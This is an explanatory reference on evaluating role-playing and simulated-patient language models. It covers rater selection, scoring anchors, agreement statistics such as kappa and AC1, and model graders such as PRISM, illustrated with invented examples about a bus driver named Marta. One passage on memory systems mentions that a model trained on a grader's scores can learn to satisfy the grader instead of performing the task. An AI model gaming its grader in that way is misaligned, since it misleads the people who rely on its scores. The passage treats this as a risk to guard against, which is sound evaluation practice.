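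Measures of realism can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested several by deliberately adding faults to a simulator, which a sound measure should then score lower. They started with real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. A model replayed each session as the user, first normally and then with one of ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, changing the user's writing style or approving broken work.

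The researchers' own measures work at three levels:

- *Usefulness:* whether the simulated users' reactions rank competing agents in the same order as a reference ranking, here based on real users' reactions.
- *Population:* whether simulated users as a group act like real ones, for instance in how often they report a bug or how they respond to an error.
- *Individual session:* whether each simulated user keeps the original user's goal, requirements and manner.

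Together, these measures detected all ten faults, while three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers both chose the faults and designed the new measures, which gave their set an advantage.

The population measures completely missed one fault, which cut the simulator's sessions short. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so shortening its sessions brought its figures closer to theirs. Some scores rose even though the simulated users were leaving before they could check the work properly. A session-level measure detected the fault because some of the original user's requirements were missing.

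It is also much easier to detect a fault across many sessions than to identify a single bad session. The researchers pooled five faults that affect individual sessions and set a cut-off that let through 5% of the damaged replays. Only 10% of the undamaged replays passed that cut-off on their best measure. These scores are therefore better for comparing simulators than for deciding whether to discard one conversation. The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none came first at all three levels.

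### Simulated patients and the Maastricht scale

The Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients (MaSP), published in 2004, is one of the scales for rating actors who play patients. It covers both the authenticity of the performance and its value for teaching.

In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale for models that play patients with cognitive impairment. Raters read a conversation and score 20 statements on a five-point scale. Ten statements concern authenticity and ten concern training, with a separate average for each set. The authenticity statements mix two of the standards from the start of this reference. The grouping and wording below do not come from the scale.

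| Standard | Authenticity statements |
|---|---|
| Fidelity and consistency | The difficulties match the case description. They stay stable through the conversation. The patient rarely drops out of character. |
| Realism | The impairment is clinically plausible. The patient sounds like a real outpatient, has fitting emotions and understands questions as someone with this impairment would. The replies are repetitive or templated (reverse-scored). The difficulties are not theatrical. The conversation could be a real consultation. |

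The researchers' own system, StsPatient, alters a small model's internal activations for a randomly chosen share of the words it writes. A larger share makes the impairment more severe. A simulated patient with mild memory problems can describe where they keep their pill organiser, while one with severe problems forgets what it is for.

The main comparison system was GPT-5 with PATIENT-ψ, which gives the model a diagram of the patient's beliefs and coping strategies. Five graduate students rated conversations in which a human played the therapist. The two systems scored almost the same for authenticity, 3.94 for StsPatient and 3.91 for PATIENT-ψ, but the raters recognised the intended impairment in 82% of StsPatient's conversations and only 58% of PATIENT-ψ's. A simulated patient can evidently seem authentic while showing the wrong symptoms, so testers who use the scale should also ask raters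 to name the impairment.

The study included no real patients or actors, so nobody knows what score a real patient would get on this version of the scale. A simulated patient's score of 3.94 would be very close to the real average if that were 4.0, but noticeably below it if it were 4.8. Adding a few unlabelled transcripts of real consultations, with the patients' consent, would show roughly where the real average lies.

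### When a realistic patient seems inconsistent

Averaging all ten authenticity statements can also hide a conflict between them, since a patient who behaves more like a real person may seem less stable. This conflict may have arisen in *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026). The system first maps how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Anxiety, for example, may stop someone from talking about their troubles, which leaves them more isolated and so more anxious. A second model then uses the map to play the patient.

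Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat. They then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which system was which. Of the four systems, SimAI was rated highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5. One rater praised its portrayal of a severely depressed patient who gave short, exhausted answers such as "Numb". But it scored 3.87 for role consistency, below the best rival's 4.47.

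Li and colleagues suggest that the raters may have mistaken believable variety for inconsistency. SimAI's patients varied more than the other systems' patients when the researchers ran the same short profile four times. However, each rater interviewed each system only once, so raters couldn't have seen variation between runs. A rater could have noticed a patient who changed during the interview or didn't match the profile the rater had just written.

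The second possibility fits SimAI's method of filling gaps in a profile with plausible connections. On an automatic check of agreement with the profile, SimAI scored 0.941, while the most faithful rival scored 0.994. SimAI also runs on a small model, which may have made mistakes. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations, but asking raters to mark each line that seemed inconsistent would help.

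How much a character should vary between runs depends partly on the profile. A two-sentence profile of an anxious man fits many anxious men, so he can reasonably behave differently each time. A longer profile allows less variation, and in SimAI's tests variation generally fell as the researchers fixed more of the patient's attributes. An examiner who needs every student to meet the same patient should write a long profile and expect little variation. For practice sessions, a short profile that produces several different patients may be more useful.

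Data about a group doesn't show how much one person's answers should vary. If 35 of 100 real drivers agree to the terms on the phone, Marta shouldn't necessarily agree in 35 of 100 runs. The 35 may be people who trust their manager or already have another job, and Marta would refuse nearly every time.

Simulated patients can be both realistic and accurate. When Yang and colleagues combined their rewriting step with one that recalled only the part of the record relevant to the current topic, factual precision rose to 93.3% and realism stayed high at 4.17. Real patients forget things and change their minds, but they seldom alter the facts of their medical history. A grader can therefore be strict about facts and more flexible about behaviour.

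When a character's behaviour changes, the grader should look for a cause. Suppose Marta demands a letter during a phone call, then signs the form unread the next evening. If the manager has only said please, the change is a fault. It is believable if Lena has just rung from a hospital in Leeds and the last train leaves in ten minutes, when it would be stranger for Marta to stay and read every page.

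## Getting reliable judgements from human raters

Suppose two raters score Marta's answer to the depot manager, "Nine years short of my pension. Put it in writing." One gives it 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 3. They may have read different instructions, understood the scale differently or disagreed about how a bus driver would take bad news. Careful planning can remove the first two causes. The third may be a real difference of opinion, and the results should show it.

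### Choosing the raters

The right raters depend on the component being scored and on the character. Anyone who reads carefully can check Marta's facts against a ten-line profile, so crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are good enough. Bus drivers would judge her reactions better. Rating a character from a book or series requires fans, who know the source, and rating a simulated patient requires clinicians, who know how patients talk.

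*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, similarly notes that combined judgements from non-experts can be reliable for general tasks, but specialist fields often need experts. A group of similar experts may also agree closely because they share biases. Cultural background also affects how raters interpret a reply. When Lena offers to take her mother to Spain and Marta replies, "What's wrong with the garden?", some raters will hear an affectionate joke and others a snub.

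For their simulated questions about opioid recovery, Kaur and colleagues chose raters who resembled the people being simulated. The raters lived in the United States, spoke mainly English and were active on Reddit, where the real questions came from. These criteria select people who know how Reddit users write but may not know what recovery from addiction is like. A tester who needs raters with both kinds of knowledge would also need to recruit for familiarity with recovery.

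### What the raters see

Raters need the whole conversation, since single replies don't show repetition. They also need the profile or source text to judge fidelity, and samples of the character's speech to judge style. For realism, it is better to show the conversation alone first and ask whether a real person could have said the character's lines. Otherwise, raters who have just read that the character distrusts officials may accept any rude reply as realistic.

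Raters should not see the model's name, any automatic score or one another's ratings. In *RoleFUZZER*, for example, raters of the simulated users saw the full transcript and the role description, but not the decisions of the program that monitored those users for consistency.

Raters can also hold the conversation themselves. A doctor who suspects that a simulated patient has forgotten their medication can ask about it, which a reader of a transcript cannot do. But each rater then scores a different conversation, so two scores may differ because the patient behaved differently rather than because the raters disagree.

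### Scores, comparisons and separate components

A rater can score one performance on a scale or choose the better of two. Choosing is often easier, but it doesn't show whether either performance is good.

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) had five PhD candidates compare role-plays produced with its training method against those from untrained models and other training methods. They judged role-plays based on 20 test samples for each of three base models, and recorded a win, tie or loss for the paper's method. The method won 70% of comparisons with the untrained models and 55% to 60% of those with other training methods. Win rates should be reported with loss rates, because 55% wins and 10% losses is a much stronger result than 55% wins and 45% losses.

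The PhD candidates considered four qualities but gave a single verdict, so we can't tell which quality decided it. *Persona-Pruner* (2026) had 50 participants rank replies separately for human-likeness, character fidelity and storyline quality, then averaged the three ranks. A reader interested only in authenticity can use the fidelity ranks alone.

Scoring each quality separately can reveal differences even when all the scores are high. *RoleFUZZER*'s raters found 95.3% of the simulated users' messages acceptable for staying in role but only 87.1% acceptable for sounding natural.

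A separate scale for each component works best for most tests. Asking raters to compare replies from two models is useful when the models score almost the same and the tester has to pick one. The order of the two replies should then be random, in case raters favour whichever they read first.

### Writing the anchors

An *anchor* describes what a particular score means. Without anchors, one rater may use 3 for "acceptable" and another for "disappointing". These anchors for Marta's expression style use invented answers to the passenger who asks what it's like to drive at night.

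| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Her sentences are short and plain. Jokes are deadpan and she leaves them unexplained. She adapts to the listener but remains recognisable. | "Quiet. Then the pubs shut." |
| 3 | Nothing sounds wrong, but many drivers could have said it, or she explains more than she would, or she reuses a phrase. | "It's quiet, mostly. You get used to it. Some nights are busier than others." |
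| 1 | She sounds like an assistant or a customer-service email, or she is a caricature who jokes instead of answering. | "Night driving has its challenges, but connecting with passengers makes it so rewarding!" |

Scores of 2 and 4 are for performances that fall between two descriptions. The instructions should tell raters to ignore wrong facts and unlikely decisions on this scale, since other scales cover those. For example, if Marta forgets that Ray is dead, taking a point off her style would count that mistake twice.

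### Training and numbers

Raters should practise on replies that are not part of the test. In *DynSess*, Zhang and colleagues explained their four dimensions and the scoring criteria to three annotators before scoring began. James adds that novices become more consistent with feedback and good examples. For Marta, ten practice replies would be enough. The raters would score them alone and then discuss the differences, and the tester would rewrite any anchor that caused confusion. After that, raters should work separately, because scores agreed in discussion can't show whether the rubric works.

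Raters also need enough time. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may even raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, raters who are in a hurry and all give every reply a 4 will agree perfectly.

At least two people must score the same replies for agreement to be measured. Jun and colleagues had three annotators but divided the characters among them, so each performance got one rating. This covers more characters for the same money, but if one annotator was unusually strict, the characters they rated would look worse. A compromise is to have raters score some of the same items and divide the rest. If two raters disagree on a pass-or-fail judgement, a third can break the tie.

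The number of replies matters as much as the number of raters. If a model passes 90 of 100 independent replies, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 83% to 94%. Adding raters makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't make up for having too few replies.

### Four measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they barely read the replies.

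*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, E:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned passes and fails at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. If D is the observed disagreement and D′ is the disagreement expected by chance, then

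α = 1 − D / D′

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 5 and 4 counts as 1, and one between 5 and 1 counts as 16. Plain kappa treats the two as equal, although there is a weighted version. These properties make alpha a good choice for Marta's anchored scales.

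*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but calculates E differently. For pass or fail verdicts, E = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. This is based on the idea that raters guess only on some items, and that an even mix of passes and fails may be a sign of more guessing. AC2 is a related measure for ordered scales.

### When nearly everything passes

The measures give different results when most replies pass, as they will with a good model. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), for instance, three people each judged at least 88% of a simulated client's replies to be coherent.

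Take an invented test in which two raters judge 100 of Marta's replies:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 replies, so percentage agreement is 0.90. Each rater passes 90% of the replies. At random, they would both pass a reply 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so kappa's E is 0.82:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

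For AC1, E is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18:

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88

Alpha is 0.45, slightly higher than kappa here because of a small-sample correction. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by AC1's inventor, describes the correction.

So the same 100 replies give 0.44 or 0.88. The argument for AC1 is that kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two on clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, where pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, the lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

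Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show why a high AC1 can mislead. If two raters each pass 90 of 100 replies, they agree least when they fail no reply in common. They then agree on 80 passes and no fails, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. If both raters passed 90% of replies at random, AC1 would be about 0.78, which makes Marta's 0.88 less impressive. Vach and Gerke also object to applying kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial", to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher.

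Their criticism is convincing, but kappa also has to be interpreted carefully. If one rater passes everything, kappa is exactly zero, however often the other agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms. A zero of this kind means the test contains no evidence that the rater can recognise a bad item, but it doesn't show that they were guessing.

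It helps to measure agreement on passes and fails separately, an approach that *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains for medical tests. In Marta's case, the two raters gave 180 passes in total, 170 of them to replies that both passed, so agreement on passes is 0.94. They gave 20 fails, 10 of them to replies that both failed, so agreement on fails is 0.50.

The two raters therefore agree that the model usually plays Marta acceptably, but often disagree about which replies are bad. Their pass rate is good enough for a rough description of the model, but their judgements of which replies fail are too unreliable to train a model grader or to decide which faults to fix. Few replies failed, so the kappa of 0.44 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.73.

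The tester should publish the table of four counts, since a reader can calculate every measure from it. The tester should then ask both raters about the ten disputed replies, revise the anchors and try again with a new sample that contains more bad replies. If half the replies had been bad and the raters had still agreed on 90%, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.80. Such a sample is useful for testing the raters, but its pass rate does not describe the model's normal performance.

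### Two checks by physicians

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that act as general practitioners. GPT-4o-mini plays the patients, using real medical records and personas such as an impatient or forgetful person. Two senior physicians checked 32 consultations, two for each of 16 models playing the doctor. They saw the patient's record and persona settings and answered three yes-or-no questions.

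| Question | Unit | Yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message agree with the record? | Patient message | 96.9% | 0.98 |
| Could a real patient have said it? | Patient message | 93.8% | 0.92 |
| Does the behaviour fit the persona? | Whole consultation | 87.5% | 0.81 |

The design is good because the questions are specific, the raters are qualified, and each doctor model was paired with one standard and one difficult patient. The factual score is probably too high, though, because the physicians had to answer yes for greetings and other messages with no clinical content.

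The persona result is based on very few failures. If 28 of 32 consultations passed, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about 72% to 95%. If all four failures involved difficult patients, only 75% of those patients were convincing.

The kappa of 0.81 is also inconsistent with the yes rate of 87.5%, which means the two physicians gave eight no answers between them. Kappa would be 1 if they both failed the same four consultations, and about 0.71 if they agreed on only three of the four. No division of the eight answers gives 0.81, so the paper must have calculated one of the figures in some other way, or one of them is wrong. A single consultation can move kappa by almost 0.3, which is a good reason to be cautious about agreement figures from such small samples.

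*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) simulates patients who are about to leave hospital and need to understand their treatment. Two emergency physicians each talked with 48 of these patients and rated five statements about personality, education, health literacy, memory and medical coherence from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). At least 91% of the ratings for each statement were 3 or 4, and none was 1. The personality statement drew the most disagreement, at 8%.

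This is encouraging, but the paper gives no agreement coefficient for these ratings. The 48 patients also included only about ten with each of the five personalities, and some personalities were much harder to play than others. In the main experiment of 12,800 conversations, 16.9% of those with distrustful patients failed to finish properly, compared with 2.2% of those with neutral ones. In most failures, a monitoring program stopped the patient for breaking character. A human check should therefore include extra distrustful patients and report their scores separately.

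A second check in the same study shows that raters can have high agreement even when their scores barely separate better conversations from worse ones. The two physicians rated the quality of the model that explained the treatment, using a five-point scale with a description for every score. On the 20 conversations they both rated, the average AC2 was 0.87, but the average rank correlation was only 0.21, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.49. One physician had given 5 for clarity to 42 of 45 conversations, and the other tended to score about a point lower. They agreed that the conversations were good but agreed little on which were better. Describing each score is not enough to solve this problem if nearly every performance fits the top two descriptions.

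### When raters agree for the wrong reason

James stresses that agreement between raters shows consistency, not accuracy. Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake, so the tester also needs other checks.

Raters who see a model grader's verdict first, as *ARCANE*'s annotators did, may shift their own judgements towards it. A sign of this is that they agree with the grader more than independent raters agree with one another. The tester can check by showing the grader's score on a random half of the replies and hiding it on the rest. If raters match the grader much more often when they can see its score, only the ratings made without seeing it are usable as evidence that the grader works.

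Raters can also mistake fluent writing for good role-play. Marta's first reply to her manager, which thanks him for the news, should get 5 for facts and 1 for style. A rater who gives it 4 for both, and whose component scores rise and fall together across the whole test, is probably judging general quality. Jun and colleagues' human score can't reveal this problem because it combines fidelity to the character with the quality of the dialogue. A useful check is to give some raters the wrong profile, such as one for a chatty, cheerful driver. If Marta's scores hardly change, the raters are not using the profile.

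Raters who don't know the character miss mistakes that sound plausible. If Marta offers to email the signed form, a rater who has only skimmed her profile will see nothing wrong. Raters may agree closely because they have all missed the same error. The tester can plant a few such errors among the replies and count how many each rater catches. For a character from a book, it also helps to compare fans' ratings with those of people who haven't read it. If the two groups differ only on replies that depend on the plot, that suggests the non-readers don't know enough to judge those replies.

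Differences of taste need the opposite treatment, because the mistake is to remove them. Suppose Marta asks, "Who's telling my regulars?" and hangs up. Here are two invented sets of scores for this reaction:

| Panel | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First panel | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 |
| Second panel | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 |

Suppose one panel of raters agrees that a reply is fairly good, while in another panel three people love it and two don't believe it. Such splits can reflect real differences in taste. In PALATE, for example, five users had four different favourite models between them. To tell taste from carelessness, the tester can give the raters some of the same replies again a week later. Raters who repeat their own scores but still differ from one another have stable opinions.

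A short written reason for each low score shows what the rater objected to. The two low scorers may think that Marta would never hang up before hearing the terms, which is an objection about her character, or they may dislike rudeness, which matters for appeal but not for authenticity. If the objection is about her character, the report should include both readings of Marta and the number of raters who held each.

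## Getting reliable judgements from model graders

A test of ten models over many long conversations can produce thousands of replies, far more than a few human raters can score, so most studies use a model grader for most of the scoring. A model grader is fast and cheap, but it can make the same mistake every time, and scoring more replies won't correct that. Before relying on the grader, the tester needs to compare its scores with human scores and check whether it catches known errors.

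### The main kinds of grader

| Method | What the grader does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Gives the performance a number, such as 4 out of 5 | Fluent writing can hide a fault, and many replies tie |
| Separate criteria | Scores facts, style and reactions one at a time | A strong general impression can still affect every score |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two replies | Both may be bad, and their order can affect the choice |
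| Deductions | Lists faults and subtracts points for each | A reply that risks nothing loses nothing |
| Trained grader | Predicts the scores people would give, after training on human ratings | May fail on new kinds of character or on newer models |

The best-known deduction method comes from CoSER, a benchmark of characters from novels. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model under test plays a character for 30 turns while a second model plays everyone else. GPT-4o then grades the whole conversation for storyline consistency, human-likeness, fidelity to the character and storyline quality. Each score starts at 100, and GPT-4o deducts points for each flaw it finds.

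Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, use a simple version of this method for models that imitate social media influencers. The grader rates the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5, and

score = max(0, 100 − 5 × total severity)

In an invented example, Marta's cheerful reply to the depot manager might have three flaws: excitement about losing her job (severity 5), a customer-service tone (4) and thanks for the bad news (3). The severities total 12, so the score is 40. CoSER's original formula also gives some points back for length, but Peng and colleagues left this out because their replies average only about ten words.

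The method's main advantage is that a person can easily check a list of flaws. However, like a count of contradictions, it can favour replies that avoid saying anything that could be faulted. For one influencer, a model given only a short profile averaged 96.0 for factual memory, slightly more than the researchers' own method (95.6). The researchers explain that replies to comments seldom need facts about the influencer, so there is little to penalise.

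CharacterEval uses a trained grader called BaichuanCharRM, which scores 12 qualities from 1 to 5. CharacterBench and *Crab* (2025) also have trained graders, and *Crab*'s is called RoleRM. A tester can keep using the same version of a downloadable grader for years, whereas a commercial model may change or disappear. However, the human ratings used to train the grader become outdated. CharacterEval dates from 2024, so its grader was trained on replies from much weaker models and may miss the subtler faults of current ones.

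### Can a grader recognise a character?

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a skill they consider the minimum for a grader. The model reads one line by a known character, a reply by an unknown one, and profiles of four candidates. It then estimates how likely each candidate is to have given the reply.

The test has 26,208 exchanges from 771 English novels and 1,658 from Chinese screenplays. The wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right one's. Another 699 exchanges come from videos in which experts explain a subject to a child, a teenager, two levels of student and a fellow expert. For these, the model has to choose among the five levels.

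The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8% and GPT-4o scored 40.9%. Guessing would give about 25%, and twenty students averaged 90.8%.

The 22-point gap is hard to interpret because the models and the students answered different questions. The researchers had removed very short replies and every question on which one strong model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%. This reduced the set from more than 110,000 questions to 28,565. The models would probably have scored higher on the full set.

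The students answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. The researchers argue that this makes the comparison cautious, since people did well even where a strong model failed. The result is good evidence that models have blind spots people don't share, but choosing questions for those blind spots also exaggerates the difference. These figures don't show how far apart people and models would be on an ordinary sample. The students' average also depends mostly on novels, where they got 93% right. They got 60% right on the screenplays, but each student answered only three of those questions.

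Some of the questions are faulty. Of the five examples the paper discusses, one lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as different people. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer, although the researchers' explanation points to his son Tyrion.

A grader of role-play also has an easier task in one respect, because it already knows who is supposed to be speaking, but the paper's main example shows why the test is still relevant. In a passage from the novel, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron answers, "You're getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy, Harry." A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% probability that the speaker was Hermione, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. A grader that judged by style alone would mark down this genuine line, so a tester should always run some genuine lines through the grader.

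In the same study, models trained to reason were better graders. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Two models that ByteDance had trained for role-play did worse than the general models they were based on. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped, but the benefit levelled off by five. Taking a majority vote over several answers made almost no difference.

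All these models are out of date, and newer ones may do much better. The benchmark is public, so a tester can run it on the model they intend to use.

### Three narrower questions instead of one score

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, argue that a grader who gives one overall score is too generous to fluent replies. Their method, PRISM, replaces the overall score with questions about three dimensions:

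- *Task framing:* what the character is trying to do with the reply.
- *Interpersonal stance:* how they treat the other person.
- *Linguistic style:* how they put it.

Each question has three possible labels, worded to fit the persona. For Marta's stance towards the depot manager, A (aligned) could be "guarded and in no hurry to agree", B (indeterminate) "neutral or mixed", and C (contradictory) "grateful or eager to please". PRISM shuffles the label order in case the grader tends to pick labels in a particular position.

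The model does not write a verdict. Instead, a program reads the probability the model gives to each label and rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 1:

q(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′))

Here s(y) is the logarithm of the probability of label y, and the sum runs over all three labels. The final score is the average of q(A) over the three dimensions:

PRISM score = [q₁(A) + q₂(A) + q₃(A)] / 3

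Suppose a model grades Marta's bad reply, "Fine. I'll sign it. Ta for ringing", with these invented probabilities. For style, it gives A 0.60, B 0.15 and C 0.05, and the other 0.20 goes to words that are not labels. Dividing 0.60 by the labels' total of 0.80 gives a q(A) of 0.75. If q(A) is 0.05 for task framing and 0.25 for stance, the score is (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.35. The average is low, as it should be for a poor reply, and the separate values show that her style is not the problem.

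The researchers tested PRISM on three sets of examples. In the easy set, the wrong answer pairs a reply with the opposite personality, such as low instead of high agreeableness. In the near-miss set, each correct pairing of profile and reply comes with two wrong ones that involve a different trait, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness. The third set contains descriptions of characters such as Pinocchio, each with one suitable reply and several less suitable ones.

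These are the near-miss results, in percent. *Strict group accuracy* requires the correct pairing to score higher than both wrong ones, so a tie counts as a failure. *Pair accuracy* compares the correct pairing with one wrong pairing at a time and gives half credit for a tie.

| Grader | Strict group accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, overall score | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 68.2 | 80.9 |
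| Llama 3.1, overall score | 3.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 60.3 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, overall score | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Mistral, PRISM | 54.9 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, overall score | 44.6 | 78.9 |

An old open model with PRISM easily beats GPT-5.4 on the strict measure, but much of its lead comes from ties. Llama scored only 3.9%, when random guessing without ties would score 33%, because it used a five-point scale and often gave several pairings the same score. PRISM's scores are decimals and rarely tie. When ties get half credit, Qwen's improvement shrinks from 32 points to 9, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 24 points to 2.

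PRISM also helped less when the researchers compared correct and incorrect examples across a whole set. This comparison (the AUC) matters to a tester who wants one pass mark for every reply. GPT-5.4 with a plain overall score beat the best PRISM version on all three sets: 99.0 to 96.3 on the easy set, 78.0 to 76.0 on near misses and 91.2 to 84.2 on described characters. On described characters, PRISM with Qwen did no better than telling Qwen to consider the three dimensions before giving a score, and PRISM with Mistral did worse than giving Mistral the same instruction (78.9 against 83.9).

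For described characters, style alone ranked more pairs correctly than the average of all three dimensions in both Llama and Mistral. On near misses, using any one dimension raised Qwen's strict accuracy from 36.5% to at least 61%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from specific labels and finer scores, with averaging adding a little more.

Even people found the near misses difficult. Three annotators rated 50 of the groups, and their strict accuracy was 75%. In one example, someone has just finished a book with a friend's help. The "agreeable" reply thanks the friend warmly and the "extraverted" one thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks, but a kind person might well say either.

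PRISM needs the label probabilities, which are easy to get from open-weight models but not from every commercial service. A tester can roughly estimate them by asking a commercial model the same question 20 times and counting its answers, but this costs 20 times as much. PRISM also doesn't cover persona facts, so a tester would still need to check those claim by claim.

### What to show the grader

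A model that has read a great deal about Beethoven may be able to judge an imitation of him from memory. It knows nothing about Marta, or about most living people. Peng and colleagues faced this problem with six influencers on a Taiwanese investment forum, and gave their grader, GPT-4.1, three kinds of reference material:

- a profile of 50 to 100 words
- a selection of notes on the influencer's memories, style or reactions, depending on which the grader was scoring
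- the reply that the influencer actually wrote

A note on reactions links a situation to a feeling and a response. For example, the influencer gets angry at an insult and responds with a sharp rebuff. A program grouped similar notes and took a typical one from each group to cover varied behaviour. The notes came from a later period than the examples available to the role-playing model, so a model couldn't score well just by repeating posts that were also given to the grader.

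The grader's average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.56, which is good enough to spot large differences. But the figure applies to the material as a whole, so it doesn't show which part helped. CharacterBench tested GPT-4 with and without the relevant fragment, which gives more direct evidence that such material helps.

Human raters scored the two best methods almost equally, but the grader scored the researchers' own method higher. That method gives the role-playing model notes on memories, style and reactions, while the other shows it nine of the influencer's past exchanges. Human raters gave them 3.68 and 3.67 out of 5, respectively. For five of the influencers, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the role, the grader gave the researchers' method 61.1 for style and 75.8 for reactions, against 57.1 and 72.4 for the other.

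The paper suggests that the human study was too small to detect fine differences. Another possible reason is that the same procedure produced both the grader's notes and the notes used in the paper's method. A grader may give higher scores to replies based on material that resembles its answer key. To rule this out, a tester could have people write the grader's notes independently.

Showing the grader the real reply is also risky, because the grader may mark other believable reactions as wrong. It is safer to give the grader the character's full profile, the sample lines held back from the role-playing model, and the range of acceptable reactions the tester wrote down in advance. The wrong-profile check for human raters also works for model graders.

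### When 99% agreement says little

Researchers often defend a model grader by showing that a second one agrees with it, but how much this proves depends on what "agree" means. *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems for role-playing models, using GPT-5.1 to score the replies for information, logic, character consistency and attractiveness. Gemini 3 Pro rescored a sample from three of the systems, and the paper reports agreement above 99% for each system.

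The formula behind this figure is

agreement = 1 − average of |a − b| / a

Here a and b are the two graders' average scores for one quality, and the formula averages over the four qualities. For example, for the system with no memory, GPT-5.1's averages were 3.65, 3.29, 4.08 and 4.02, and Gemini's were 3.68, 3.32, 4.10 and 4.04, so the formula gives 99.3%.

Because the formula compares averages, it can't detect disagreement about individual replies. Suppose one grader gives two of Marta's replies 5 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 5. They disagree completely, but both average 3, so the formula gives 100% agreement.

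The formula also produces high figures when we use it to compare two memory systems that are supposed to differ, instead of two graders. By GPT-5.1's scores, the researchers' best system and a rival called O-Mem "agree" at about 95%, although the paper treats the gap between them as an important improvement. Even the system with no memory reaches about 89% against the best one. On a five-point scale where nearly every average lies between 3 and 4.5, a figure in the nineties is almost guaranteed.

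The same study has better evidence for its grader. On 200 questions, GPT-5.1's scores for individual replies correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. Gemini also ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5.1, with similar gaps between their scores.

The second grader was particularly useful because GPT-5.1 had also supplied the scores used to train the researchers' best system. A model trained this way can learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of learning to play the role. That probably didn't matter much here, since a version trained without GPT-5.1's scores did almost as well (4.15 against 4.16). Even so, it is better to use different graders for training and testing.

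### Planting errors

The most direct test of a grader is to give it replies with known faults. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with descriptions of 100 people, written from survey records. The graders had to check each description against its record.

The first comparison was a weak test of the two graders because almost all the descriptions were good. For coverage of important facts, 591 of the 600 human scores were 5, so a grader could have matched people very well by giving 5 every time. DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash looked equally good in this comparison. They gave identical scores on 498 of 500 items, and each was within one point of the average of six human raters 94% of the time.

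The researchers then planted one error in each description and counted how often the relevant score fell by at least one point. They left out invalid responses, so the totals vary slightly.

| Planted error | DeepSeek Flash | GLM Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 18 of 25 | 23 of 23 |
| Unsupported addition | 11 of 25 | 23 of 24 |
| Omitted fact | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Contradiction | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

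Two graders that had seemed interchangeable differed greatly, especially on omissions. A tester who had chosen DeepSeek because it agreed with people would have had a grader that almost never detected missing information.

When a description contained a contradiction, GLM often lowered the scores for other qualities too. Only 58% of those other scores stayed at 4 or above, compared with all of DeepSeek's. A grader like GLM is good at finding bad performances but less reliable at identifying which component failed.

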